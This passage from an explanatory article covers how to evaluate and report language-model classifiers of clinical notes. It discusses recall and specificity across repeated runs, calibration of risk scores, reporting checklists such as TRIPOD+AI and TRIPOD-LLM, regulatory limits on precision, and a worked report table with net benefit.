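A third method is to run the same prompt several times and count the yes answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers yes 80% of the time for every true case and 30% of the time for every non-case, with each run independent. Five runs then give these choices:

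| Flag the note if | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At least one answer is yes | 99.97% | 17% |
| At least three are yes | 94% | 84% |
| All five are yes | 33% | 99.8% |

Real models offer less choice than this because they tend to repeat their answers. The systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested sometimes gave the same wrong answer on all three runs, which would make that answer look certain.

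Researchers can also try several prompts, from lenient to strict, and plot each as a separate point. But when GPT-4-turbo answered the admission question, recall stayed at 98% or more under all four prompts. Researchers can infer little from points so close together about what a much stricter setting would do.

#### Whether the scores are accurate probabilities

Scores that rank patients well can still be badly wrong as probabilities. GPT-5.3 Instant ranked Kuo and colleagues' patients with bleeding in the brain well by risk of death, but only about 44% of those it gave a risk above 86% died. A doctor who took these scores literally would greatly overestimate their risk.

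Token probabilities can be just as misleading. For MedGemma-27B, the cutoff that best separated normal chest radiographs from abnormal ones was 0.005, not 0.5. Stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether the record contains an answer. In Chatrath and colleagues' liver-failure case, confident yes answers had no support in the record.

A hospital can partly correct these errors by taking a few hundred labelled notes, fitting a simple regression of the true label on the model's score, and using the result to convert later scores into probabilities. This recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't improve discrimination. As Flores and colleagues point out, the probabilities don't need to be accurate everywhere. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, patients with a stated risk near 10% need to really have about that risk, but confusing a risk of 80% with one of 95%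 would not change the decision.

### Reporting guidelines and regulators

Researchers following TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024 for studies of prediction models, should explain how they chose any cutoff, give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, and report performance with confidence intervals. STARD, the checklist for diagnostic tests that STARD-AI builds on, calls for the cutoff, the reason for it, and a table of test results against the reference standard. Readers can use the four counts in that table to calculate precision, recall and other measures at that cutoff. TRIPOD-LLM, the version for language models, also calls for the model version, the prompt and the settings, which matter because adding one sentence to the prompt can move the operating point a long way.

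Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, stress that the TRIPOD+AI checklist is a framework for transparency and that readers often mistake it for a mark of quality. A separate tool, PROBAST+AI, helps reviewers judge the risk of bias. Some papers also claim compliance with little evidence. In *Interpretable machine learning analysis of the impact of tranexamic acid*, a box headed "TRIPOD+AI checklist" reproduces definitions from the guideline's glossary, with the word "Yes" after terms such as "class imbalance", but does not explain how the researchers handled imbalance.

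Regulatory approval gives little assurance about precision. Klontzas and colleagues report that studies submitted for approval commonly have a prevalence of around 50%, mainly because a realistic prevalence would require a very large sample. The clot-detection tool was cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had the European CE mark. Its precision would be 95% at 50% prevalence, compared with 37% at the 3% prevalence in their example. They advise hospitals to test each tool on their own patients and note that vendors often leave this testing to the buyer.

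US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from FDA clearance. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A language model may help a doctor do this by quoting the relevant passage from a note. But the condition doesn't cover how often the model's flags are right, so a hospital still has to measure precision itself.

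### A model report for the 10,000-note example

A useful report on a yes-or-no classifier can fit on one page. It should begin with the exact question, the model version, the full prompt and any cutoff, and explain who chose the cutoff and on which data. It should also describe how the researchers selected the notes and who set the reference labels. The figures for the 10,000-note example would look like this, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions.

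| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 475 | |
| False positives | 1,900 | |
| False negatives | 25 | |
| True negatives | 7,600 | |
| Prevalence | 5.0% (500 of 10,000) | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Flag rate | 23.75% (2,375 of 10,000) | 22.9% to 24.6% |
| Precision | 20.0% (475 of 2,375) | 18.4% to 21.7% |
| Recall | 95.0% (475 of 500) | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| Specificity | 80.0% (7,600 of 9,500) | 79.2% to 80.8% |
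| Charts read per true case found | 5.0 | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| True cases among unflagged notes | 0.33% (25 of 7,625) | 0.22% to 0.48% |
| Precision if prevalence were 2% | 8.8% | |
| Precision if prevalence were 10% | 34.5% | |

The intervals account only for chance variation in sampling, not for mistakes in the reference labels or differences between hospitals. They also assume that each note belongs to a different patient. If some patients contributed several notes, the researchers should calculate the intervals by resampling patients, because notes about the same person tend to share errors.

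The last measure to report is net benefit, over a range of thresholds that clinicians should choose for the specific treatment before they see the results. For ADNEX, the range was 5% to 40%, based on discussions with clinicians from several countries. The table below covers 2% to 25%, and treating no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

| Treatment threshold | Treat flagged patients | Treat everyone |
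|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.044 | +0.031 |
| 5% | +0.038 | 0.000 |
| 10% | +0.026 | −0.056 |
| 15% | +0.014 | −0.118 |
| 20% | 0.000 | −0.188 |
| 25% | −0.016 | −0.267 |

A hospital considering a treatment with a 10% threshold could act on these flags directly. With a 25% threshold, it would need someone to review each flagged chart first.
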